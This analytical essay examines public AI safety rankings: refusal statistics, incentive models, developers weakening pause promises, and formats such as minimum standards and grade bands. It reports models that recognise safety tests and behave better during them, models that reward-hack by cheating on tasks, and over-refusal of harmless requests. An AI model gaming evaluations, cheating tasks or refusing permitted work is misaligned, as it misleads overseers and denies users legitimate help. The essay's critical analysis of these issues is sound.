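A model can also look safe by refusing every request, which makes it useless. In *DeepSight*, ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash accepted every harmless request and refused only 36% of harmful ones. InternLM3, a small Chinese model, refused 81% of harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones than most models did. In one of its rankings, Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, orders models by how much harmful help they give and sensibly shows beside each score how often the model refuses harmless requests.

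### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI has said that newer AI models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a story listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* news page.

An AI model may learn to recognise tests and behave differently during them without its developer intending it, so an honest developer can still report a misleading score. Drugs can't do this. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, but only because engineers had written software for that purpose.

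Suppose model A behaves harmfully in 10% of difficult situations but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will behave harmfully in only 2% of tests. Model B behaves harmfully in 5% of difficult situations and never recognises a test, so its measured rate is 5%. A ranking based on these tests would put A first, although it behaves harmfully twice as often in difficult situations outside testing. Adding more tests of the same kind would make the measured rates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

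*DeepSight* included a test for this kind of behaviour, and the 14 models averaged 95%. That is reassuring, but developers have since replaced most of those models with more capable ones. Testers can make their tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use. If a model behaves much better in tests than in those records, its ranking is a poor guide to how it behaves in real use.

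### Two kinds of race

Supporters hope that rankings will make developers compete on safety. FAR.AI wants to "turn security into a race worth winning". In principle, customers could prefer safer models, and skilled researchers with several well-paid options could prefer safer companies. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public assessments when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

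The same developers also compete on other leaderboards that reward capability. Suppose two equal developers each have 120 researchers. A safety ranking is worth $20 million in extra sales and a capability ranking is worth $100 million, and each developer wins a share of each prize equal to its share of the researchers working on it. If developers care only about these prizes, each will assign

researchers on safety = 120 × S / (S + C),

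where S is the value of the safety prize and C is the value of the capability prize. That gives 20 researchers. Without the safety ranking there would be none, so the ranking helps. But if the capability prize grew to $220 million, the number would fall to 10, even though the safety ranking was as prominent as before.

Tests of dangerous abilities could increase the reward for building more capable models, because a high hacking score can attract customers as well as worry governments. Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, which the Future of Life Institute says alarmed leaders in finance, technology and government. This probably also impressed customers, and investors might take a high score as a sign that a developer is ahead.

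Testers can reduce this problem by measuring safeguards separately from abilities. A developer gains little prestige from a model that is easy to misuse, so a ranking like FAR.AI's gives it a reason to strengthen its safeguards without rewarding it for building a more dangerous model.

How much customers respond to safety rankings probably depends on the hazard. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI models, includes scores for reward hacking. In these tests, that means cheating to complete an ordinary task. A business that uses AI to write software has an obvious reason to avoid a model that cheats. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help strangers make chemical weapons, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Governments and employees are more likely than customers to act on scores for that kind of hazard.

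Rankings also have a serious limit in preventing misuse, because a criminal refused by the safest model can try the others. Suppose four models are equally capable, and three become ten times harder to misuse while the fourth stays the same. Anyone willing to switch to the fourth is as dangerous as before. A ranking that encourages the leaders to improve therefore does little to prevent misuse unless it also gets the lowest-ranked company to improve.

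xAI may have stopped trying to improve its ranking. It fell from fourth place to seventh in the July 2026 index and, for the first time since the first edition, did not return the survey. One case proves little, but it fits Xiao's model of ratings, in which firms give up on a standard they find too costly to meet.

### Have companies changed what they do?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. He pointed out that more than half of them had taken part, compared with very few at first. Participation suggests that companies care about their grades, but not that they have made their models safer.

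Some developers have improved their written safety policies. Meta published a more detailed policy and rose from sixth to fourth in the index, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI updated theirs. But the index links these updates to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and California now requires large developers to publish such policies. The companies might have made the same changes without the rankings.

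The longest record comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which Stanford researchers and others score developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. Some developers disclosed new information at the researchers' request, which is good evidence that the index had an effect. In 2025 the average fell to 40. The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, including xAI and DeepSeek, so the fall exaggerates any change in behaviour. Still, if the first two editions made developers more open, the effect doesn't seem to have lasted. A high score also doesn't show that a developer's models are safe, since a company can be open about a dangerous model.

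The best evidence that the rankings don't push developers toward safety comes from promises to pause. Several developers had said they would stop developing or releasing a model if it became too dangerous to control. According to the July 2026 index, its top four companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or dropped such promises, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

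If all the leading companies retreat from their pause promises together, their ranking stays the same. Absolute grades can still fall, and the experts did criticise the companies for "moving goalpost". But of the four companies, only OpenAI received a lower grade than in December. Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept theirs, and Meta's rose. The pause promises are only part of what the experts assess, so improvements elsewhere may have offset the retreat.

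Stelling and colleagues describe a similar case at xAI. A draft of its safety policy set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the limits in the draft. The final policy, published in August, did not include those limits.

Rankings may still do some good. Companies might have retreated further without them, and there is no similar group of unranked developers for comparison. Rankings have also made the retreats easier to see. But competition seems to have influenced the largest promises more than safety grades did.

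### Minimums, bands and delays

Most of these rankings give a single order, but outside testers have also tried other ways of reporting results, such as combining a firm minimum with separate scores. Alongside its ranking, FAR.AI published a *Minimal Standard for Safeguards*, which lists attacks that any advanced model should withstand. FAR.AI included only attacks that at least one developer already defends against, so a company can hardly call the standard impossible to meet. This approach resembles Wagner's proposal to judge chemicals against the best products on the market.

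SaferAI's study similarly finds that a company adopting all the best practices in the 12 policies would score 54%, three times the median. A developer may find that figure more useful than its own rank, because it comes with a list of things that competitors have already promised to do.

A minimum standard also helps against a criminal who tries every model, because it puts pressure on the weakest developer instead of rewarding the strongest. FAR.AI says that meeting its standard does not prove a model is secure. Its testers kept some attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to pass by preparing only for the known ones.

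Gray Swan's tracker, for example, reports separate scores. It covers 78 models and keeps its test questions private. The company says it publishes every result, so developers can't choose which ones the public sees. The table gives the results for three models from November 2026. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
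| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt gets past the safeguards, and the last gives the share of tasks in which the model cheated. The models rank in the same order on all three hazards here, so the choice of weights would not change the overall ranking.

Error ranges would make the table more useful. If Gray Swan had tried 1,000 independent attacks on each model, Astra's lead over Sol on chemical misuse would be about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. Its lead over Gemini 4 Neon would be about five standard errors. If a government decided that any score below 4% was acceptable, both OpenAI models would pass and the difference between them wouldn't matter much.

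Grade bands are simpler to read. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent by comparing their rate of unsafe answers with a reference system's. If the reference system gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, a chatbot with a rate between 1% and 3% is graded Good, between 3% and 6% Fair, and above 6% Poor. An Excellent requires a rate below 0.1%, whatever the reference system's rate.

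As with any grades, the reward for improving depends on the cutoffs. A developer that cut its rate from 5.9% to 3.1% would still have a Fair, while one that went from 3.1% to 2.9% would move up to a Good. If most models improve, MLCommons will have to choose a better reference system, or nearly all models will reach the top grades, as nearly all cars did under NHTSA's star ratings.

MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduces another measure, the "Resilience Gap", which shows how much less safe a model becomes under attack. The gap would mislead if published alone. A model that gives safe answers 95% of the time normally and 85% under attack has a gap of 10 points. One that drops from 60% to 58% has a gap of 2 points, but it is much less safe in both conditions.

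All these formats need testers to agree on what to measure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or how they compare across models. Until there is one, a developer can pass one group's test, fail another's and advertise only the test it passed.

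Developers may also influence the result by choosing the tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign them to companies, with fees from developers that opt in. This would remove the auditor's incentive to please the company that hired it. The proposal overstates the problem in saying that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by companies or testers they select, since outside groups can test released models themselves. An assigned auditor would help most before release, when testers depend on the developer for access.

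Finally, testers could delay publication. If they gave a developer 90 days to fix a weakness before announcing it, attackers would have less chance to exploit it, and the developer would have less to fear from allowing the test. But AI models change so quickly that the results might be out of date by the time they were published. Gray Swan's tracker lists three versions of Google's Gemini 4 dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. Even if a developer replaced its model only every four months, a 90-day delay would leave customers about one month to use the results.

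Testers could avoid most of this problem by publishing the score immediately and the method later. But criminals can use even a score to choose which model to try first, so for the most dangerous hazards testers might have to withhold it until the developer has had a chance to fix the weakness.
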